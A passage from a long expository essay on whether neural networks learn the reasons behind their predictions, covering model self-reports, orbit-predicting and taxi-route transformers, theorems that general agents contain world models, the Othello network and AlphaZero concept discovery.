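They also found evidence that written reasoning helps the model reach its answer. When they suppressed the ten most active representations in the set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at answering school mathematics problems directly, but its performance fell substantially less when it could write out the steps. They think the written steps store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally. Written steps can therefore be part of how the model reaches an answer even if, as the hint tests show, they leave out other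 things that influenced it.

### A reason that the model never represented

Even if training eventually produces models that accurately report everything about their mechanisms, their reports will depend only on their weights and the prompt. If two different worlds would have produced the same weights, a model given the same prompt will give the same report in both, so it cannot be right in both about a fact that differs between them.

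The pneumonia model, which would be identical in the two invented hospitals, is one example of this, and Plunkett and colleagues' experiment is another. In that experiment, a perfect report of Macbeth's preferences would consist of five numbers. Those numbers led to a low loss because the researchers had generated them randomly and used them to make the training examples, but the examples did not contain that fact.

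Training on better explanations doesn't remove this limit. Li and colleagues took their training answers from what their tools found in the network, so those answers can't include a fact that the network lacks. Trainers could write the reason into the training answers, and the model might learn it, but then the explanation would come from the trainers, who would need to know it already.

Unlike the pneumonia model and most ball catchers, language models are trained on a great deal of science and mathematics. Haiku's training text presumably included many explanations of why a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. So its weights may well contain the reason its addition works, even if the addition circuit never uses it. A researcher could then extract a correct reason from the model, but that reason would come from textbooks and would not show that the model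 adds by understanding it.

### Recalling a reason or working it out

One reply to this argument is that a model can work out the reason when asked, even if it never stored it. Chapman derived the rule for the gaze angle through algebra, not introspection. A language model given a description of the rule could do the same algebra, and its explanation would be correct if the algebra was.

This reply works for explaining the world, but an explanation worked out afterwards is a different kind of evidence from a reason the system used to reach its answer. If the system used the reason, its behaviour should change when the reason no longer applies. For example, a doctor who knows that asthma patients survive because they get intensive care would stop relying on their low death rate if intensive care closed. If the system only worked out the reason later, its behaviour may not change. Its success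 at the task also doesn't support the explanation, just as a fielder's catches don't support his theory about the highest point of the ball's flight.

Researchers can use the methods described above to tell the two apart:

- **Ask an outsider.** Give the same question and the same evidence to another model of similar ability. If it produces an equally good explanation, the first model needed no inside information. A close relative is a poor outsider, as the Llama results show.
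- **Withhold the evidence.** Ask in a new conversation that contains none of the model's earlier answers, and ask about something that common sense can't supply, such as random weights.
- **Change the mechanism.** Feucht and colleagues removed two neurons that help Llama tell odd sums from even ones. A model with access to its own addition should describe it differently after such a change, while a model that repeats the schoolbook method should not.
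- **Look before asking.** Search the activations for the reason while the model is doing the task, then remove it and see whether performance suffers. If the reason appears only after the question, the model probably worked it out in response.

The last method can mislead researchers who look only in the reportable set. The model had been using the line length all along to break lines, but the length was missing from the set until someone asked for it. Researchers who checked only the set would have wrongly concluded that the model worked out the length in response to the question. To rule out recall, they also have to search the rest of the activations, for instance with probes, and failing to find the information is weaker evidence than finding it.

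Working out the reason afresh also doesn't make up for missing evidence. A model that analyzes the pneumonia records like an outside scientist may suggest that treatment explains the asthma rule, because its training data included medical texts. Testing that explanation in a particular hospital requires the same additional records that a human researcher would need.

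## Predicting orbits and routes without the underlying law or map

A language model that gives a correct reason may have taken it from a textbook. To test whether a network can get from good predictions to the law behind them, researchers therefore train one from scratch, on observations alone, in a field where people already know the law.

Planetary orbits are a good test case because astronomers could predict them before they could explain them. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which let him predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the Sun, and his law also solved problems unrelated to predicting orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well also learns Newton's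 law.

### A network trained on orbits

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions either weekly or every six months. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

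The network's predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, and it could also generate long orbits accurately. Under Newton's laws, the next position follows from the state of the system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network with Newtonian mechanics as its world model would base its predictions on this state, but one that only continued familiar curves might score just as well.

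### The inductive bias probe

Many functions fit any small set of examples, so every learning system has to favour some of them when it extrapolates. This tendency is its inductive bias. A network that represents the state of a solar system should favour functions of that state, as a physicist would. The inductive bias probe tests for this by retraining the whole network, so it is not a probe in the usual sense. It works as follows:

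1. Choose a simple function of the state, such as a weighted sum of the masses, positions and velocities.
2. Compute its value for 100 examples from different simulated orbits.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples.
4. Record what the copy predicts for other orbits.
5. Repeat this for 100 functions, starting from the original network each time.
6. Check whether orbits in similar states tend to get similar predictions, and orbits in different states different ones.

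For comparison, a simple model called the oracle learns the same tasks with access to the true state. The probe doesn't score individual predictions as right or wrong, because 100 examples can fit more than one reasonable answer.

In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, a walker starts on the first of five squares in a row and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square. If a new task labels each square 0 or 1, a network that keeps track of the square should give both sequences the same label. A transformer scored 0.48 on this test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, even though its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that passes a running summary from step to step, scored 0.78.

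The orbit network did poorly too. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Newton's law beside the recovered formulas

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. They first used our solar system and supplied 1 percent of the true forces, but the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and looked for a formula to summarise its predictions.

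They used symbolic regression for this. Ordinary regression fits the numbers in a formula the researcher has chosen, while symbolic regression also searches for the formula. The program combines the variables with operations such as division and sine, and looks for a short expression that fits the data well. The variables were the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between planet and star. The researchers repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems.

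| Forces | Formula (∝ means "is proportional to") |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁·m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. In the formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5, distance has no effect, and none of the five formulas contains both masses and the distance. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in every sample, so the search itself did not cause the errors.

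Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, and they attribute this to heuristics that work for one task and fail on others. The formulas are good evidence that the predicted forces do not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network contains five laws, since symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers. If the predictions are mostly errors, the formula describes the errors, which can differ from sample to sample. The formulas also do not show how the network predicts orbits, because they summarise its predictions on a different task that it learned later.

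### Whether the orbits required a force

The network may not have needed Newton's law to fit its training data. The researchers left out the planets' small pull on one another and computed the positions from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. A network that fitted ellipses and moved the planets along them at the right speed would therefore be correct on every training example. It would fail only in cases such as a second planet coming close enough to disturb the first.

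The positions also leave out something that the force depends on. Newton's second law says that a planet's acceleration is the force divided by its mass:

acceleration = (G·m₁·m₂ / r²) / m₁ = G·m₂ / r²

The planet's mass m₁ cancels, so a heavy and a light planet starting from the same place at the same velocity follow practically the same orbit. No network could work out m₁ from the orbit, just as nobody could work out from the pneumonia records how the patients would have done at home. The oracle was given the masses directly, so part of its lead may come from information that isn't in the positions.

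Missing masses do not explain the whole failure. Vafa and colleagues tried to compensate for them in the larger force experiment by including two force values from every test system in the tuning data. These values reveal the combined effect of the masses, leaving only the distance to account for. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range and tested it on orbits for which it had already received some of the answers. It still did badly, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/e^r. Under this formula, the force weakens with distance, but at the wrong rate. Between r = 10 and r = 11, it falls by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.2 under Newton's law.

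### Whether fine-tuning erased what was there

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that fine-tuning may destroy what the test is meant to measure, because it changes all the network's weights. They repeated the orbit experiment and also trained a linear probe on the original network with its weights frozen. The table shows how well the forces predicted by each method correlated with the true forces on 50 test sets from outside the training range.

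| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 |

The low score for raw positions means that the probe could not have computed the answers by itself. The researchers also compared the network's activations before and after fine-tuning. Information about speed and distance became weaker, while information about mass survived. They blame the tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, although the original training had covered many masses. This explanation fits the test on our solar system best, because Vafa and colleagues drew the stars' masses for their larger experiment from the same range as in the original training.

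Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulations of exploding stars, but the networks predicted them badly. When a probe estimated the total internal energy from the frozen activations, it was off by about 140 percent on average. After full fine-tuning, the error fell to 18 percent, presumably because the network had learned the answer from the tuning data.

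Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's output and got a formula that they describe as an approximation. It contains the 1/r² term from Newton's law, but also a remainder, absent from that law, that depends on the distance and the star's mass. The researchers did not test whether altering the force in the activations would change the predicted orbit, so the network may not use that force in its predictions.

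### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the original network hadn't learned the law, starting with its tokens. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more related than any other two, so the network has to learn from data that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only 0.86, and circular orbits came out as four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map can't calculate distances precisely, let alone forces. In smaller experiments, doubling the number of intervals meant that the network needed about 2.2 times as much training data to learn an equally good map.

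Networks trained on plain numbers instead of tokens accumulated small errors as they fed their own predictions back in, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the networks robust to such errors, and they then predicted orbits better than networks trained on tokens.

Even this network did not always learn Newton's law. When it could use the last 100 positions, a probe could recover the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. When Liu and colleagues limited it to the last two positions, the probe recovered the force more accurately than the ellipse.

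| Positions the network can use | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough because Newton's law describes acceleration, and for a short time step Δt the acceleration determines how far the next position departs from a straight line:

next = 2·current − previous − Δt²·G·M·current / r³

Here M is the mass of the star, which sits at the origin, and each position is a pair of coordinates. Suppose G·M = 1, the orbit is a circle of radius 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the previous position is (0.9801, −0.1987) and the current one is (1, 0), the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as the next position. The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

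The formula also makes the high R² for the force less surprising. Any network that predicts accurately from two positions has to compute the last term in some form, and that term is the star's pull multiplied by a constant. With 100 positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse, which turned out to be more accurate because small errors in single positions matter less.

Liu and colleagues made the problem easier than the original by giving every star the same mass. If the masses varied, two positions would not determine the next one, because the strength of the pull would be unknown. The network would need at least a third position to infer it.

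Their results are compatible with those of Internò and colleagues, although one group stresses the poor map and the other finds the force. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83. Both groups found that an ordinary network trained on long sequences contained rough information about the force, and only the network restricted to two positions contained precise information.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

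The orbit experiment followed a study of street directions, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took the start and end points of New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes from a slightly altered map, and a third on random walks.

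All three networks chose a legal turn nearly 100 percent of the time. When the first network generated routes between new pairs of intersections, 97 percent were the shortest possible.

Legal turns are a weak test, though. The researchers give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

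They therefore added a test that looks further ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, they can continue in the same ways from there. The network trained on random routes passed this test about half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes passed it 10 percent of the time.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions, adding streets wherever a route needed one. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and many would have needed bridges to cross over others. To check whether random errors could explain this, the researchers inserted them into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

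The practical problem appeared when the networks had to handle detours. The researchers tested this by replacing some of each network's turns with a random legal turn and counting the rides that were still valid.

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

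The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so replacing 1 percent of turns should affect roughly a third of rides. About a third failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail. The network trained on random routes handled detours much better, but when the researchers replaced 75 percent of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, only 51 percent of its rides were valid.

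### The street map inside the network

Vafa and colleagues concluded from these tests that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map. But in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the random-route network and found a nearly complete street map in them.

For each intersection, the researchers averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a pattern for that place. They then identified the taxi's position by finding the pattern closest to the current activations. For 99.6 percent of intersections, this method was correct at least 90 percent of the time.

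To test whether the network uses these patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with that of another intersection. Suppose the taxi is one turn away from its destination and should go north. They substituted the pattern for an intersection from which the destination lies one turn to the west. In 93 percent of 200 such cases, the network chose the turn that was right for the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8 percent of cases when they used the patterns of random intersections.

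The model also represented the streets between intersections. For 77 percent of streets, when the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and supplied a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other.

A network with a good map can still produce impossible routes if it misidentifies the taxi's current intersection. It represents thousands of intersections as patterns of activity that overlap within a small part of the available space, so activity for one intersection partly activates the patterns for others. The signal for the true position weakens late in a long ride if the destination is still far away. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the network outputs a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible from the taxi's actual position.

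Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data, compared with 5.4 percent of the positions in the test that produced the strange map. A typical test ride started 32 moves from its destination, while training rides started about 9 moves away. The failures therefore result largely from distribution shift.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout a ride, the share of rides with only legal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Success in their version of the detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent. This supports their explanation, although many detour attempts still failed.

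Many mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. If the network confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still possible, and it can use its earlier positions to find its place again. Vafa and colleagues had seen similar grouping by legal moves in networks trained on the board game Othello and taken it as a sign of an incomplete world model. In the taxi network, this grouping exists alongside a detailed map and protects the network from some errors.

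The original verdict looks much sounder for the networks trained on shortest routes. In the smaller one, only 13 percent of intersections met the standard that 99.6 percent met in the random-route network, and a probe for the streets was right 24 percent of the time. Yet Vafa and colleagues' own probe had named the correct intersection in 91 percent of examples. How much of a map researchers find depends partly on which probe they use and what standard they set.

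The training data made the largest difference in these comparisons, but the network's design and training task also mattered. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi problem from adding layers and almost none from widening them. It also describes a training method in which the network predicts its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size trained on random routes, one with this extra task and one without. A probe recovered 95 percent of the streets from the network with the extra task and 82 percent from the other, but their success rates under detours were almost the same, at 78.5 and 77.5 percent.

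### What a failed extraction shows

A failed extraction is good evidence of how a network will behave under the test conditions. A driver who relies on the shortest-route network will probably get lost after a detour, whatever the network's activations contain. Anyone who fine-tunes the orbit network as Vafa and colleagues did will get the wrong forces, even if the original network contained better information about them.

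The failure alone does not show whether the information was missing, present but unused, or lost during the test. In the taxi case, Beckmann and colleagues answered this question for one network by finding the map and then changing the network's position on it. In the orbit studies, Internò and colleagues and Liu and colleagues read forces and ellipses from the activations, but neither group changed those activations to see whether the predicted orbit changed accordingly. An experimenter could, for example, insert the activity for a stronger pull and check whether the next predicted position shifts towards the star.

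In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue from the orbit experiment that interpreting a network explains the network and not the world, and that researchers who want explanations have to encourage them during training. The taxi network is an exception to the first claim. The street layout explains why its turns are legal, and the network contains that layout, so someone with no other map of Manhattan could learn a good deal about the streets from it. But they would first have to name the intersections, because Beckmann and colleagues used the real map to label the patterns.

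Liu and colleagues' results support the second claim, because a change in training determined whether the network represented ellipses or forces. But they chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they acknowledge that their probes could find only what they thought to look for. Someone studying an unknown law would not know how many positions to choose or what to look for. They would probably prefer the network with 100 positions, since it predicted better, and they would extract Kepler's explanation from it.

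## When broad competence requires a model of the environment

The ball catchers, the wheel builders and the orbit network could all succeed without representing why their methods worked, because each had one task in one setting. A system that has to reach many different goals, or keep working when its surroundings change, may need a model of its environment.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that broad competence does not require a model of the environment. He proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent (a system that chooses actions to achieve something) can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby does not refute him, despite the paper's title, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The proof establishes much less than the title suggests, because a controller that did the same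 thing in every situation could count as a model.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved two theorems that make a better case against Brooks. Each shows how to reconstruct a model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent.

### Coping with changed conditions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision, such as a forecast, and receives a utility, a number that measures how well the decision turned out. The environment is a causal model, in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others, and the probabilities of each variable's values depend on its direct causes.

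A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or by swapping its yes and no values. A mixture makes one change with probability q and another otherwise. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

According to the theorem, if an agent knows which change has occurred and keeps its regret low under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence its utility. The model is exact if the regret is zero. For small regret, the errors in the model's probabilities are at most proportional to the regret, though weak causal links may be missing.

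The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, and that no single decision is best regardless of the environment's probabilities. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. It can fail, for example, if a variable changes how widely the outcomes vary but never their average, because the best decision then stays the same.

The invented pneumonia patients with asthma can illustrate the proof. Suppose an agent forecasts whether a simulated patient will live or die and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers tell it that with probability q the patient will receive a certain kind of care, and will otherwise die regardless. If p is the risk of death under that care, then:

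probability of death = q·p + (1 − q)

As q rises, a perfect forecaster switches from "dies" to "lives" when this probability falls to one half. The switching point therefore reveals the risk:

p = 1 − 1/(2q)

| Care | Forecast switches at q = | Risk of death this reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.526 | 5% |
| Ordinary ward | 0.588 | 15% |
| At home | 0.714 | 30% |

Together the three risks form a small causal model. The hospital's records contained only the first, so an agent trained only on them could not have known when to switch in the other two cases. Richens and Everitt argue more generally that an agent cannot learn to cope with all these changes from training data that do not determine the causal model. The failure of the pneumonia model is therefore consistent with their theorem.

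The agent in this example only makes forecasts. The theorem would not cover an agent that decided where to treat patients, because those decisions would change the patients' risk of death. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the proof to such cases.

The claim about what an agent has learned also depends on the agent handling changes in its environment without retraining. An agent that received new data after every change could learn a separate rule each time. The causal model would then follow from all those data together, and the agent might not have contained it beforehand.

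### Reaching many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. Here the agent's actions do change its surroundings. The theorem uses these definitions:

- **Environment:** a finite set of states and at least two actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, the agent can see the current state, and it can get from any state to any other.
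- **Goal:** a sequence of steps, each of which asks for a particular state or action now, next or eventually. A goal may also offer several sequences joined by "or". Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence.
- **Competence:** for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0.1 achieves at least 90 percent of what a perfect agent would.

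The agent must also be deterministic, which means that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. Even an agent with half the success rate of a perfect one has to encode this probability to within 0.065 at depth 201. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the permitted error at depth 201 is still about 0.01, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

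### Finding a probability from a robot's choices

Imagine a robot in front of a stiff door. Each push takes it through with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it was, and it can always come back and try again. Researchers want to find this probability from the robot's choices alone, so they give it a goal that it can reach in either of two ways:

- ring a bell, then push ten times and get through at most k times;
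- flash a light, then push ten times and get through more than k times.

The robot has to push ten times whichever result it picks, and it can't influence how many pushes succeed. It can only pick the likelier result, and its first move shows which one it picked. The researchers repeat the question for each value of k.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | A perfect robot's opening move |
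|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Light |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Light |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Bell |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Bell |

The robot switches at k = 7, so the researchers estimate the probability as 7/10. A perfect robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. Longer goals narrow this range. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 70, which puts the probability between 0.694 and 0.704.

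A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point. If δ = 0.4, it needs to achieve only 60 percent of the best possible chance of success. At k = 7 the best chance is 62 percent, so the light, with 38 percent, is just good enough. The robot may then wait until k = 8 to switch, in which case the researchers will estimate 0.8. The bound allows for such errors. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces the complete model.

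### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that this result does not hold for agents whose goals all concern the state right after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect at every goal of this kind, we cannot use its choices to narrow down any transition probability.

Suppose a red button opens a door 70 percent of the time and a green one 60 percent. An agent that wants the door open on the next step presses red. It would also press red if the chances were 7 and 6 percent, so its choice shows which button is better but not how well either works. The formal proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities.

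The two results do not cover every task. Reaching a single distant destination is a goal of depth 1, for which the error bound is infinite, but it is not a one-step goal either. The theorems therefore do not show whether the taxi networks had to learn a street map. They also do not apply to the orbit network, which chose no actions.

### How broad the competence has to be

Both theorems assume an agent that can cope with a very large number of changes to its environment. If each of the pneumonia model's 46 variables had only two possible values, there would be about 9 × 10²¹ ways to fix some of them and leave the others alone, not counting mixtures of interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but they do not prove how much.

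The 2025 proof needs far fewer goals than the theorem's statement suggests, only one per transition for each value of k. But each goal is complicated. Written out in full, the goal for ten pushes joins 1,024 sequences of successes and failures.

Richens and colleagues also give a simpler procedure with a weaker guarantee, which compares only two sequences. The robot chooses between ten successes in a row (a 2.8 percent chance) and a run of failures. It prefers two failures (9 percent) to the ten successes, but not three (2.7 percent), and from this switch the researchers would estimate the probability of success at about 0.72. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that competence at goals made of just two sequences is enough for an accurate model.

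Cifuentes also removes the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and sees the whole state of its environment. Agents that choose partly at random still have to encode a model, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because the robot could toss a coin to choose between the bell and the light. It would then succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance, without any information about the door.

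Richens and colleagues tested their simpler procedure on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then used only the agents' choices to recover the transition probabilities. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because they had learned the environment poorly.

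Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition, yet the procedure still worked. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice. But the agents planned with a learned model that the researchers had built into them. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model, but not how well it would work on an agent without one built in.

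### Whether information in the choices counts as a model

A robot could pass the test with the door by following a stored instruction to flash the light up to k = 6 and ring the bell from k = 7. The researchers would recover 0.7 from its choices, although that number appears nowhere in its program. The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that an agent's policy, the rule that links situations and goals to actions, contains the information in a world model. They accept that it does not show that the agent uses such a model to plan.

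One can reply that stored answers soon become impractical. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that could reach all of them could hardly store a separate answer for each and would have to compute its answers from something they share. This is plausible but not part of the proof, and the shared part could be a set of heuristics rather than a list of probabilities.

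The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, since researchers use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for predictive models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria that depend on a network's internals. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table, and see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

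In their definition, a world model is a simplified description of the world that researchers can read from the network's activations. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it might be the robot's position on a floor plan. There must be two simple functions that give the same result:

g(activations) ≈ φ(world)

Here φ reduces the real living room to a position on the plan, and g, usually a linear probe, reads that position from the activations. Without the requirement of simplicity, almost anything would qualify, because a complicated enough g could do the work itself. Three further conditions rule out trivial cases:

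| Condition | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the description from the raw input | Information that was already easy to read in the data |
| Emergent | No equally simple function can read it from the output | A quantity that the task directly asked for |
| Causal | Changing the representation changes the output as the description predicts | Information that the network contains but does not use |

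Linear probes can read geographical facts from language models, but counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of such facts. Finding the map inside a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model did more than learn which words occur together.

A network trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews illustrates the causal condition. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron did not determine the next character, so it was only a partial model of what the network needed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow for local world models, which work only for some inputs, and they suspect researchers will find nothing better in general-purpose systems.

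The forces that a probe found in the orbit network meet the first of these criteria but have not been tested on the third. The map in the taxi network trained on random routes meets the third.

Richens and colleagues argue that a trained probe may leave it unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or both. Their own procedure avoids this problem because it trains nothing. They also warn of circular reasoning, because assuming that an agent responds sensibly to changes in its representation is close to assuming that it has a causal model. This objection is weaker when researchers actually change the representation, since the network could fail to respond as predicted. Richens and colleagues concede that probes may succeed where their procedure fails, for example when an agent has a good model but plans badly.

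Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria require only a representation of the current state, so a network could satisfy them without representing what any action would do. The 2025 theorem, by contrast, is about how actions change the state.

### The Othello network

The best-known evidence for an internal world model comes from Othello, a board game in which players turn over lines of discs they have trapped. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board. To do this properly, the network had to keep track of the discs, because each move can change the colour of several discs placed earlier.

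Researchers then found a representation of the board in the network's activations, according to Richens and Everitt's summary. In 2023 Neel Nanda reported that this representation was linear, so a simple probe could read it. When researchers altered it, the network predicted moves that fit the altered board. This worked even for boards outside the range of the training games, which is hard to explain if the network only repeated familiar sequences.

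But other analyses from 2023 found that the network also relied on various brittle heuristics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept both findings in their 2025 paper. They suspect that many networks combine a world model with heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of their behaviour.

Heuristics could also help produce the network's internal board. For example, a rule might mark a disc as flipped if the opponent has just played on one side of it and already has a disc on the other. This rule works when a single disc is trapped but misses longer lines. Many such rules could together produce a mostly correct board, much as a bag of heuristics can produce a sum. A probe could then read the board, and editing the board could change the network's moves, even if no part of the network contained the general rule for flipping discs. The experiments on the Othello network are therefore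 good evidence that it has an internal board and uses it, but weaker evidence that it contains the rules of the game.

### Whose concepts the recovered model uses

Richens and Everitt hope that their theorem can help people understand systems that AI can already predict or control. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes accurately but, according to a 2022 study they cite, had not improved understanding of how proteins fold. They argue that researchers can always extract an interpretable causal model from a controller that is capable and robust enough.

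The model is interpretable largely because of what the researchers already know. In the 2024 proof, they start with the list of variables and the agent's utility function, and learn only the arrows and the probabilities. In the 2025 procedure, they have to know the states and actions to write the goals. If an agent relied on distinctions that nobody had named, the researchers wouldn't know which questions to ask.

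The recovered model may also be too detailed to explain much. The model of the small environment in the 2025 experiment is a table of 2,000 probabilities. A similar table for a solar system would show where each planet goes next, but someone would still have to work out Newton's law of gravity from it.

Such a table can leave out causes. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a boiler change in the same time step. Richens and colleagues show that the transition probabilities generally do not determine which of two such variables drives the other. An agent can reach every goal in that environment without knowing this, but it would need to know it to cope with a change such as a new valve that holds the pressure constant. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

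Human explanations also simplify in ways that these formal models do not. Lange and Kording compare two accounts of a broken vase. In one, the impact stressed the material beyond its strength, and cracks spread through a network of molecules. In the other, the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. Both are correct, but only from the second can the owner learn to keep the cat away from the shelf. They add that people readily apply what they know about cups to bowls, which standard causal models can express only awkwardly. A causal model extracted from an agent could therefore be accurate and still need much work before a person could use it as an explanation.

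## Teaching grandmasters what a chess network has learned

To recover a model from an agent's choices, researchers have to name the states and actions in advance. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead searched AlphaZero for ideas that nobody had named and that were missing from human chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The researchers then tried to teach the ideas to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles.

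*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, even though it trained without human games. But researchers have to define a concept before they can train a probe to detect it, so Schut and colleagues needed a different method to find concepts people didn't already know.

### From better and worse lines to a concept

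AlphaZero combines a network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses both to try out sequences of moves, called lines, before AlphaZero chooses its move.

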